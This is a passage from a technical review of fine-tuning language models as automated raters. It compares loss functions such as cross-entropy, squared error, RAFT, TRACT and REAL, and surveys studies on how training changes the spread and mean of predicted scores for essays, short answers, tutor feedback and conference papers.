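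Then the developer decides which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to some of the weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training fewer weights saves a lot of memory. The studies below differ in this choice and in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how the choice affects the score distribution.

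In each training step, the model scores a small batch of items, a loss function measures how far the results are from the human scores, and an optimizer changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. *The Order Matters* (2026) gives typical settings for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: an update after every eight texts, a learning rate of 0.0002, and a limit of 2,048 tokens per text. The limit is worth checking, because the model can't judge an essay's conclusion if the software has cut it off.

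The same paper shows that fine-tuning a small model does not always work. Models rated five parts of student essays, such as the claim and the conclusion, and the measure of success was F1, which falls with both missed labels and false alarms. Training the small model separately on each part raised F1 for four of the five, for example from 14% to 62% on the lead. But an untuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better than the fine-tuned model on all five parts, including conclusions, where it reached 60% compared with 12%.

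### Score tokens and numerical heads

A fine-tuned rater can output its score as a token, as a prompted rater does. The developer can then use either the written score or the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. In *ALMA*, switching to the mean improved the judge by 17 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests which of two responses a judge prefers.

The alternative is a numerical head, a small new layer that turns the model's internal activations into one number, which then has to be converted to a valid score. The scorer in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) returns a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers rescale and round to the nearest valid score. For TOEFL essays, they rescale it to between 1 and 5 and label anything below 2.25 low and anything above 3.75 high. Cutoffs like these are part of the rater, because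 moving the upper one from 3.75 to 3.5 would put more essays in the high band without any change to the model.

### Cross-entropy and the distance between scores

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for score tokens. If h is the human score and p(h) is the probability that the model gives it,

loss = −log p(h)

When the target is a single score, cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives that score. Suppose people gave an essay a 5 and two models each put 0.6 on 5. One puts the remaining 0.4 on 4, and the other puts it on 1. Both have a loss of 0.51, although the second model's mistake is four times as large.

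With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy still leads to the right probabilities, because the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each score matches how often human raters give that score to similar essays. Averaging these probabilities over many essays reproduces the human score distribution.

A rater can compress the scores it writes even if its probabilities are perfect. If people give 10% of essays a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, a model that has learned nothing about quality minimizes cross-entropy by returning those five probabilities for every essay. Its most likely score is then always 3. A real rater can tell essays apart to some extent, but it writes a 5 only where 5 is the single most likely score, and that will often be true of fewer essays than people give a 5.

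Lukasik and colleagues prove that, on a scale from 0 to 5, a model with exactly the right probabilities can in the worst case write a score that is 2.5 points from the average human score. This happens when half of the human scores are 0 and half are 5, because the average is 2.5 but the model has to write either 0 or 5.

### Why squared error narrows the spread

Squared error takes distance into account, since a miss by four points costs 16 times as much as a miss by one. It also compresses the scores, by an amount that follows from the formula for the mean squared difference given earlier. Suppose the model's mean is already right. Write s_H for the standard deviation of the human scores, s_P for that of the predictions, and r for their correlation. Then

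mean squared error = s_P² + s_H² − 2 × r × s_P × s_H

Completing the square gives

mean squared error = (s_P − r × s_H)² + (1 − r²) × s_H²

Only the first term depends on the spread of the predictions, and it is zero when s_P = r × s_H, so squared error is smallest when the predictions have r times the human spread. But QWK is highest when the two spreads are equal, by the formula given earlier. The table compares these two choices of spread, with squared error as a share of the human variance.

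| Correlation | QWK, smallest-error spread | QWK, human spread | Squared error, smallest-error spread | Squared error, human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

No single output is best on both measures unless the correlation is perfect. Between r × s_H and s_H, changing the spread improves one measure and worsens the other, and any spread outside that range is worse on both. The conflict almost disappears at a correlation of 0.90, which is a good reason to improve the ranking first.

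At a correlation of two thirds with the human scores, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.73 points on the scale where people give 10% of essays a 5 and 40% a 3. If the predictions are roughly bell-shaped, only about 2% of them round to a 5, and about 51% round to a 3.

Some of this narrowing is correct, because on the first ASAP essay set the true scores probably have only about 85% of the spread of one rater's scores. A model trained with squared error that predicted every true score perfectly would also have 85% of that rater's spread, and its correlation with the rater would be 0.85. The narrowing misrepresents the essays only if the spread falls below that level.

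The derivation describes the best possible predictions for new items. A model that has partly memorized its training items can have a correlation near 1 on them, so training does little to narrow the spread of its scores. On new items its scores may then spread more widely than r × s_H, and the extra spread is noise.

Predicting scores in a narrow range does not worsen their ranking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the predictions with the smallest squared error also have the highest possible correlation with the human scores, and that shifting or stretching them does not change that correlation. A developer can therefore train with squared error and then stretch the scores with the linear correction from the previous section. The developer has to estimate the stretching factor on held-out items, because the model fits its training items more closely than new ones.

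### RAFT: squared error on the score tokens

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik and colleagues introduced, applies squared error to a model that still returns score tokens. For each item it takes the probability p(k) of every allowed score k, computes the weighted mean, and compares it with the human score:

loss = (h − Σ k × p(k))²

The list of allowed scores should include both ends of the scale. *RELISH* (2026), which uses RAFT as a baseline, allows scores from 0 to 5 for one dataset and from 1 to 5 for another to match the range of the human scores.

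Lukasik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews and to rate how similar two sentences are (STS-B). These are the root mean squared errors for the 9-billion-parameter version.

| Data | Untuned, written score | Cross-entropy, written score | Cross-entropy, mean | Numerical head, squared error | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless products | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
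| Personal care | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On the reviews, the choice of loss mattered much more than the choice between tokens and a head. The two methods trained with squared error have errors within 0.03 of each other, while cross-entropy has a much larger error. The comparison favors squared error, though, because the test measures what that training minimized. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper gives the cross-entropy error for the smaller Gemma model on wireless products as 0.70 in one place and 0.83 in another.

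A model with perfect probabilities would have the same mean under either loss, so cross-entropy's disadvantage must come from imperfect training. Cross-entropy doesn't always do worse, though. *Decoding-Based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that output layers trained with cross-entropy on number tokens did as well as ordinary numerical heads on standard regression tasks, and could also represent a distribution of possible values.

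RAFT gives up that last ability. Its loss depends only on the mean, so the training makes only the mean reliable. A mean of 3 can come from a probability of 1 on the score 3 or from 0.5 each on 1 and 5, so the probabilities of individual scores may be uninformative after training. A developer who samples scores or takes the most likely ones could therefore get a strange distribution.

### TRACT and REAL: raters that explain first

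RAFT as described has no written reasoning. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add it. Their model writes an explanation e and then a score, and the loss has two parts:

loss = λ × (h − Σ k × p(k | e))² − log p(e, h)

The first part is the RAFT loss, with probabilities that now depend on the explanation. The second is cross-entropy on the text of the explanation and the score, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the second includes the score, it also discourages the odd probabilities that RAFT alone allows.

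Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from explanations that GPT-4 wrote. It then writes its own explanation and score for every training item, and the researchers replace its scores with the original ones. In the second stage, they train a fresh copy of the starting model on the new explanations and the original scores.

The second stage is needed because GPT-4's explanations reveal too much about the score. After the first stage, the model's root mean squared error on the training items was 0.12 when it read GPT-4's explanation and 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training explanations or new ones.

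With Mistral 7B, TRACT had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores on four test sets, compared with 0.557 for cross-entropy training with explanations. RAFT without explanations reached 0.623, so most of the gain did not require reasoning. Stopping TRACT after its first stage gave only 0.556.

*REAL* applies reinforcement learning to a rater that has already finished fine-tuning. For Mistral it starts from the two-stage TRACT model, and for Qwen3 from a RAFT model. The model writes several explanations for each item, and the training raises the probability of those that lead to a better score. The quantity to minimize, averaged over the model's own explanations, is

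(h − Σ k × p(k | e))² − λ × log p(h | e)

Each update changes both the explanations and the score probabilities. The probabilities need their own update because a simple reward for the right answer is too coarse. If two explanations both lead the model to write a correct 5, they get the same reward, even if the weighted mean is 4.99 after one and 4.70 after the other. Replacing the simple reward with the squared error of the written score didn't help, because that error is also the same for both explanations.

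| Model | TRACT | Reinforcement learning, reward for exact score | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |

These are average correlations on the same four test sets, from Zhang and colleagues' own training runs. For Mistral, the root mean squared error also fell, from 1.10 with TRACT to 0.97 with REAL. But on FLASK, a test set with its own rubrics, both RAFT and REAL made Qwen3 32B less accurate. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.604 untuned, 0.529 with RAFT and 0.586 with REAL.

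The main results for RAFT, TRACT and REAL don't include the distribution of the predicted scores, or even their standard deviation. RAFT's measure is squared error, which rewards a narrow spread, and the main measure for TRACT and REAL is correlation, which doesn't depend on spread. GPT-4 also produced the roughly 100,000 training scores for TRACT and REAL. These experiments are good evidence about how to train a rater toward a given set of scores, but little evidence about how closely its scores would match human scores.

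### Losses for ordered scores

An ordinal loss uses the order of the scores without treating them purely as numbers. In *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Su and Liu (2026) start with a Qwen3 8B model that already writes scores after ordinary fine-tuning. They train it further with cross-entropy over only the allowed score tokens, so the probability of other tokens doesn't affect the loss. A second version adds a penalty for the distance between the model's probability-weighted mean score and the human score.

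On the trait scores of ASAP essays, average QWK was 0.646 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.685 with the restricted cross-entropy, and 0.697 when the distance penalty was added. The distance penalty accounted for less than a quarter of the total improvement. Some of the rest may come from extra training, since both new versions started from the fine-tuned baseline.

Another approach turns one score into several yes-or-no questions. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, scored five traits of 1,783 essays as weak, fair or strong. Their model, BigBird, is an older type that reads text but doesn't write it. It estimates the probabilities that an essay is better than weak and that it is better than fair. Calling a strong essay fair gets one question wrong, and calling it weak gets both wrong, so the loss grows with the size of the error.

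On all five traits, this version agreed with human raters better than versions that treated the levels as unordered labels or as plain numbers. But the task was easier than the original because the researchers had merged a six-point scale into three levels. The model never had to separate a 5 from a 6, which is where compression causes many of its errors.

An ordinal model also needs cutoffs for its probabilities. A cutoff of 0.5 is the obvious choice, but it selects the median of the model's distribution for the essay, and medians, like means, seldom fall near the ends of the scale. Favero and colleagues tuned the cutoffs to maximize QWK. A developer who cares most about the distribution could set each cutoff so that the share of essays above it equals the human share, which builds quantile mapping into the rater.

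The vision transformer in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* was also trained with an ordinal loss, and its average scores for the clock drawings stayed close to the human ones across the whole scale. The other image models trained on human scores also stayed close, so the ordinal loss probably wasn't the main reason.

A developer can in principle train a rater directly on QWK, with 1 − QWK as the loss. This works if the model's scores are weighted means, because QWK then changes smoothly with the weights. The scores that minimize this loss have the full spread of the human scores. But QWK is calculated over a set of items, so each update needs a batch large enough to estimate means, variances and a covariance. A batch of eight essays, as in *The Order Matters*, would give very noisy estimates. Training on QWK may also bring little benefit, because the scores with the highest QWK are the predictions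 from squared-error training stretched to the human spread, and a developer can stretch them after training.

### Training on each item's label distribution

When several people score the same item, the developer can train on all of their scores instead of one summary. Using a summary can distort the score distribution. For example, if 60% of human raters give every essay a 3 and 40% give it a 4, a model trained on the most common score will give only 3s.

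*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* trains on the full split with this loss:

loss = α × KL(human split, model's probabilities) + (1 − α) × cross-entropy on the most common label

Values of α around 0.8 worked best. Training with the KL part of the loss gives the same result as training with cross-entropy on each rater's label separately, because the two losses differ only by a constant that the model can't affect.

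One of the datasets has five annotators per item, which gives only a rough estimate of how people in general would split. The method therefore shifts each human split slightly before every update, in the direction that increases the loss most, so that the model doesn't fit the exact proportions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and rating summaries from 1 to 5 (SummEval). Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most likely label matches the most common human label.

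| Training | MNLI: KL divergence | MNLI: accuracy | SummEval: KL divergence | SummEval: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 83.5% | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| Most common label | 0.74 | 89.2% | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| Human split, without shifts | 0.25 | 89.0% | 0.64 | 46.6% |
| Human split, with shifts | 0.23 | 89.0% | 0.52 | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement on the summaries came from fine-tuning itself, whatever the training target. The untuned model's KL divergence of 4.94 also overstates its error, because KL divergence becomes huge when a model gives almost no probability to a label that people used. Training on the split brought a clear further improvement on MNLI and a smaller one on the summaries, but hardly changed accuracy. All of these figures describe the spread of opinion about single items. The paper's main results don't include the distribution of scores over all the summaries.

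Collecting many labels per item is expensive, and Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested whether it is worth it. Their raters compare two responses, A and B, and state the probability p that people would prefer B. One version learned from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, by ordinary fine-tuning on the average label. The other learned from 50,000 pairs with one label each, by reinforcement learning with the reward

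1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. This reward, based on the Brier score, favours honest probabilities. If 70% of people prefer B, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70.

For Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared distance from the true split was 0.097 with ten labels per pair and 0.076 with one. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on single labels uses annotations more efficiently. But the two versions differ in both the training method and the number of different pairs, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Temperature scaling, which takes much less computation and uses one fitted number to make the untuned model's probabilities less extreme, reached 0.084.

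The "annotators" in this experiment were all personas played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a separate test with three human labels per pair, the single-label version agreed with the human majority on 73% of pairs and the ten-label version on 69%. This is the same direction as the result with simulated labels, at least for choices between two responses. It may not carry over to five-point scores, which would need their own test.

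### Rare scores and rebalanced training data

Human scores are rarely spread evenly. People had labelled 79% of the essay parts that Sanghi used as adequate, and a rater can achieve a low loss on such data while almost never using the other two labels. A common response is to rebalance the classes by repeating items with rare scores or giving them more weight in the loss.

Rebalancing changes the distribution that the model learns. With cross-entropy, multiplying the weight of score k by w(k) changes the best probability for an item from p(k) to a value proportional to

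w(k) × p(k)

Suppose again that people give the five scores to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of essays. Giving each score the same total weight requires weighting its essays by 2, 1, 0.5, 1 and 2, respectively. The table shows the effect on one essay.

| Score | True probability | Weight | Probability after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.51 |
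| Mean score | 4.05 | | 4.40 |

The most likely score changes from 4 to 5, although the essay is the same. A rater trained this way uses the ends of the scale more often, which can make compression look fixed in a histogram. But the new spread comes from the developer's weights and matches the human spread only by luck. A model that could not tell essays apart would now give each score a probability of 20%, which for a 5 is twice the share that human raters give.

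Balancing the classes has a similar effect under squared error. It raises the standard deviation of the training scores from 1.10 to 1.41 points, so the predictions spread out too.

Rebalancing can still help by making the model learn more from essays at the ends of the scale. If the rater returns token probabilities and was trained with cross-entropy, the developer can undo the side effect by dividing each score's probability by that score's training weight, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In the table, this restores 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Scores from a numerical head can't be corrected exactly in this way, so they need a correction fitted on a random sample of items with the natural mix of scores.

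Repeating rare items also adds no information about them. If only ten training essays received a 5, showing each one 20 times may teach the model to recognize those ten essays instead of what makes an essay excellent. Collecting more human-scored essays from the top of the scale would help, but the model's probabilities would still need the same adjustment, because the added essays also change the mix of scores.

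## What fine-tuning has done to score distributions

Fine-tuning usually brings a model's scores closer to human scores, at least on items like those it trained on. Its effect on the score distribution varies more. Some fine-tuned raters have nearly reproduced the human distribution, while others gave every item the same score. Despite the number of papers, the evidence is limited, because many compare fine-tuning one model with prompting another, and most report agreement but not the mean or spread of the scores.

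### The same model before and after

In the cleanest comparisons, one model scores the same kind of work before and after fine-tuning. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* (Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, 2024) does this with GPT-3.5. *ANALISIS PERBANDINGAN ZERO-SHOT DAN FINE-TUNING PADA LLM UNTUK AUTOMATED ESSAY SCORING* (Seanne, Hadah and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small open model, on school essays. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to judge feedback that AI tutors wrote for students. *When Rubrics Change* uses Llama 3.1 8B on critical-thinking essays.

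| Study | Task | Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamieh and colleagues | Short answers from US schools | QWK | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Chamieh and colleagues | Children's answers about stories and films | QWK | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Chamieh and colleagues | US citizenship questions | QWK | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Seanne and colleagues | School essays | QWK | 0.007 | 0.325 |
| *When Rubrics Change* | Critical-thinking essays | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | 0.35 |
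| Qian and colleagues | Tutor feedback | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.69 |

(Krippendorff's alpha, like the two kappas, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.)

Agreement rose in every row, but the gains for GPT-3.5 are probably overstated. Chamieh and colleagues trained it on 80% of the answers in each dataset and tested it on the rest. The zero-shot prompts covered only five of the ten school questions, and the children's questions were unavailable, so the prompted model scored those answers without knowing the question. When a reply contained no number, the researchers gave the answer a random score. All of this could lower the prompted model's agreement. But adding three scored examples raised its QWK on the school answers only to 0.22, so most of the gain there is probably real.

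Fine-tuning removed all spread from GPT-3.5's scores on three of the citizenship questions, where the model marked every answer correct. The researchers suspect overfitting. It may also be that nearly everyone answered those questions correctly, in which case a model can reach a low cross-entropy without ever marking an answer incorrect.

The Qwen model is an extreme case in the other direction. Before training, it gave practically every essay a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper reports the share as 100%, but at least one essay must have received another score, because a constant score would give a QWK of exactly zero and the reported QWK is not zero. Human raters scored 36% of the essays below 3 and 32% above it, so the model's mean was probably about right, although its scores had almost no spread.

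After training on 400 essays, Qwen matched the human score on 40 of 100 test essays, scored 51 too low and scored 9 too high. These counts and the reported squared error imply that its scores were between 0.3 and 0.6 points too low on average. Fine-tuning gave the scores some spread and some connection to quality, but it probably moved their mean further from the human mean. The root mean squared error fell only from 1.05 to 1.02, because the prompted model had already limited its error by scoring every essay near the average. The comparison is also imperfect because Seanne and colleagues tested the prompted model on all 500 essays and the fine-tuned one on only 100.

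Llama 3.1 8B changed in the same way, but less. When prompted, it used only a few common levels. Fine-tuning raised its F1 from 0.22 to 0.35 but its accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Much of the F1 gain therefore came from levels it had rarely used before. *When Rubrics Change* attributes this to exposure to the true label distribution and concludes that zero-shot prompting can't achieve the same gain. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't include scored examples or a correction fitted on an anchor set, either of which would also expose a rater to human scores.

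Huang, Palermo and Wilson (2026) compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with scored examples and fine-tuning for GPT-4o, using 1,768 essays by children in grades 3 and 4. According to a summary by Seanne and colleagues, QWK was between 0.47 and 0.60 with zero-shot prompts, 0.76 with scored examples and 0.84 after fine-tuning. Scored examples alone therefore achieved most of fine-tuning's improvement over zero-shot prompting. With a capable model, a developer should compare fine-tuning with the best few-shot prompt, because a zero-shot baseline makes the benefit of training look much larger.

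### Plain labels and explained labels

Qian and colleagues wanted a rater that could check an AI tutor's feedback before students saw it. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments. They rated six aspects of content, such as specificity and tone, from 0 to 2. They also answered seven yes-or-no questions about teaching value and three about hallucinations, defined as statements that contradict the student's work, the feedback itself or known facts.

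One version of GPT-4.1 was trained on 100 pieces of feedback with labels only, another on 45 pieces with labels and explanations written by the researchers, and a third on both sets. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels.

| Rater | All labels | Content | Teaching value | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
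| GPT-4.1, trained on plain labels | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on explained labels | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on both | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| o3-pro, few-shot | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The kappa for all labels overstates how well models agree with people. Most feedback contains no hallucinations, for example, so a model that always gives the usual answer to each question will agree with people far more than chance when all the questions are pooled. The separate columns are more informative. Training on plain labels had its clearest benefit on content, where it raised kappa to 0.32, while every prompted model stayed below 0.08. The human coders averaged 0.49 on a small calibration set.

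Training on the explained labels almost certainly made both models give every piece of feedback the same content rating. Both had a kappa of 0.00 on content, an accuracy of 67.5% and an F1 of 0.27. A model that always gave the most common of the three ratings would get exactly these figures if that rating made up 67.5% of the human labels. Prompted GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of only 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have counted the fine-tuned models as an improvement.

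This doesn't show that explanations are bad training data in general, because the explained set was less than half the size of the plain one and the coders wrote explanations mainly for items that were hard to judge. But a shortage of data can't be the only cause of the poor results, since training on both sets together gave worse results than training on the plain set alone. *TRACT* reports a similar problem with explanations from GPT-4.

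Even fine-tuning on the plain labels did not help in every case. On teaching value, accuracy rose from 81% to 84% but kappa fell from 0.52 to 0.46, which can happen when a model gives the most common answer more often. On hallucinations, prompted o3-pro beat the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. This comparison may unfairly favour o3-pro, because the human coders could consult hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while making their own.

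### Ratings of conference papers

*PRAIB*, a peer-review benchmark from May 2026, contains the closest match to a human distribution. Five models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences, between 2021 and 2025. Four were general models that worked from a prompt. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on real reviews.

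For each model, the paper adds up the differences between the model's share of each rating and the human share. Its published shares are also enough to calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the Wasserstein distance to the human ratings. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha for ICLR with the model's ratings added to those of the human reviewers, except in the first row, which gives it for the human reviewers alone.

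| Rater | Mean | Standard deviation | Summed gap (percentage points) | Wasserstein distance | Alpha, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.40 | 1.57 | – | – | 0.34 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.51 | 1.59 | 10.3 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 5.48 | 1.51 | 21.3 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.51 | 1.11 | 79.2 | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.83 | 1.48 | 86.6 | 1.43 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 126.4 | 1.47 | 0.14 |

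(The conferences changed their scales over the years, and NeurIPS moved to a six-point scale in 2025, so the figures in points mix several scales.)

OpenReviewer's ratings have almost the same mean and spread as the human ratings. Its summed gap from the human distribution is half of GPT-5's, but that measure doesn't account for the order of the ratings, and most of GPT-5's errors are shifts between neighbouring scores. OpenReviewer is only slightly closer than GPT-5 by Wasserstein distance, which does account for order, and GPT-5's mean is slightly closer to the human mean.

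Spread alone is a poor test of whether ratings match the human distribution. DeepSeek's ratings are the furthest from that distribution, even though they vary more than the human ones. They vary more because DeepSeek gave 59% of papers an 8 and 15% a 2, and rarely used the scores between 3 and 6, where human ratings cluster.

*PRAIB* concludes that training on the task matters more than model size, but its comparison can't establish this. The researchers did not test OpenReviewer's Llama model without the fine-tuning, and GPT-5 came close with no reported training on reviews. Still, the two general models of similar size, Gemma and Qwen, were lenient by more than a point, so fine-tuning is the most likely reason for OpenReviewer's accurate mean. Some of the human reviews in the benchmark may also have been in OpenReviewer's training data.

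GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about individual papers slightly more than OpenReviewer did, even though OpenReviewer had the most human-like score distribution. Adding GPT-5's scores to the human reviewers' scores raised alpha from 0.34 to 0.36 for ICLR and from 0.24 to 0.26 for NeurIPS, while adding OpenReviewer's lowered both figures by 0.02. Both models did well by this standard because the human reviewers agreed so little with each other.

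Fine-tuning seemed to make the ratings less sensitive to the prompt. With shorter instructions, GPT-5's mean rose to 6.1 and its standard deviation fell to 1.35, while DeepSeek gave 93% of papers an 8. The fine-tuned model, OpenReviewer, changed less: its mean rose only to 5.7 and its spread hardly changed. With the prompt it was trained on, however, its mean was 5.1, so a developer still has to settle on a prompt before measuring severity.

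Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and OpenReviewer's ratings did not match those of human reviewers. It gave a 4 in 77% of reviews and a 5 in 23%, whereas 42% of the human scores were 3 or lower, possibly because its training set contained mostly reviews by confident reviewers. If so, fine-tuning reproduced the distribution in the training data as intended, and the mismatch came from how the developers chose that data.

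### Partly correct answers

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, fine-tuning helped most with answers of medium quality. Israeli high-school students explained how smoking or anaemia makes exercise harder. An expert checked each answer for ten elements of a good explanation, so total scores ranged from 0 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned DictaBERT, a small Hebrew model, on answers from 669 students and compared it with large models prompted with ten scored examples for each element. They tested the models on answers from 152 other students.

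The table shows how many of the ten elements each rater judged differently from the expert. The figures for middling answers are averages over the totals from 4 to 7.

| Answers | Second human | Fine-tuned DictaBERT | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, total of 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Smoking, middling | 0.28 | 1.19 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 1.37 |
| Smoking, total of 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
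| Anaemia, total of 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia, middling | 0.27 | 1.26 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 3.95 |
| Anaemia, total of 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

On middling answers, the fine-tuned model made about half as many errors as the two GPT models. The second human rater made hardly any, so ambiguity alone does not explain the models' errors. The researchers conclude that adapting a model to the task reduces errors in the middle of the scale. However, the fine-tuned model also differs from the prompted ones in size, design and language specialization, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Claude's results also changed so much between two similar questions that its prompt may have failed on the second.

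The table doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the spread of the totals. For middling answers, a rater that misses one element and wrongly credits another still gives the right total, so errors have a clear direction only at the ends of the scale.

At those ends, the results conflict. On the smoking question, fine-tuned DictaBERT gave the worst answers an average of 0.09 and the best 9.73, a wider range than GPT-5.2's, which ran from 1.10 to 9.91. On the anaemia question, it gave complete answers only 8.82, while GPT-5.2 gave them all a 10. Fine-tuning may therefore have cost the strongest students about a point there. Each question has only about 14 test answers per total, so these averages are rough, but they are a reason to check the top of the scale separately even when a fine-tuned model makes fewer errors overall. (The trained image models for clock drawings had no such problem.)

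### Emotion labels and survey answers

Two studies outside scoring measured spread more directly. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models choose among 28 emotion labels for 2,000 Reddit comments. It compared the split among the three to five people who had labelled each comment with the split over 40 answers from each prompted model. It also included RoBERTa, an older, smaller model trained on human labels from the same collection of comments.

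The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The researchers tried three corrections on each prompted model, fitting them on comments outside the test fold, and the table gives the best result.

| Model | Uncorrected | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
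| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.449 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | – |

Score correction closed at most about a third of the gap between the prompted models and the fine-tuned RoBERTa. It can make a model that overpredicts annoyance predict it less often, but it can't identify which comments people found annoying. Where all the annotators agreed, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the prompted models. Much of its advantage therefore came from clear cases, although one would expect better modelling of human disagreement to matter most where annotators disagreed.

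Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires fine-tuning rather than a larger model. But the study includes no fine-tuned version of any model it prompted, and none of those models is the largest in its family. RoBERTa may also have been trained on some of the test comments, and its probabilities came directly from the model rather than from 40 samples. The results concern the distribution of emotion labels for each comment, and emotions have no order, so they provide little evidence about severity or compression across a set of essays.

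In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new survey questions in the role of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, using each person's profile and earlier answers. They registered the predictions before the real survey took place. They then repeated the test, using the same prompt, with two versions of GPT-4.1, each fine-tuned on data from only 85 respondents from an earlier year.

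With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the prompted model, 0.09 for both fine-tuned versions and 0.10 for real people. A small amount of training removed most of the compression, but it did not improve how the model ranked the questions by average answer. The rank correlation with the human averages was 0.71 before training, and 0.69 and 0.64 for the two fine-tuned versions.

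The extra variance also did not always bring the simulated distribution closer to the real one. The gap between them roughly halved for a question about finding an equivalent home, from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no gap. For a question about how many neighbours people know by name, it grew from 0.34 to 0.42 in one fine-tuned version and 0.53 in the other. The prompted model's answers differed detectably from the human distribution on 20 of the 22 questions, while the fine-tuned versions' answers did so on 21 and 22.

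Bafna and colleagues tested whether a model can predict what people would say about their own lives. This is a different task from judging the quality of someone's work, so the study is evidence about raters only by analogy. It compares the same model before and after training, and shows that training can correct the variance without correcting the shape of the distribution or the ranking. Training a rater could easily have the same result.

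### Fine-tuned raters against strong prompted models

The case for fine-tuning is strongest on school students' short answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 QWK results from studies that used the same ten questions from the ASAP short-answer set. The best systems were groups of models fine-tuned for one question at a time. The best result from prompting alone, with GPT-4, fell short of human agreement by about one and a half times as much as a 2012 baseline did.

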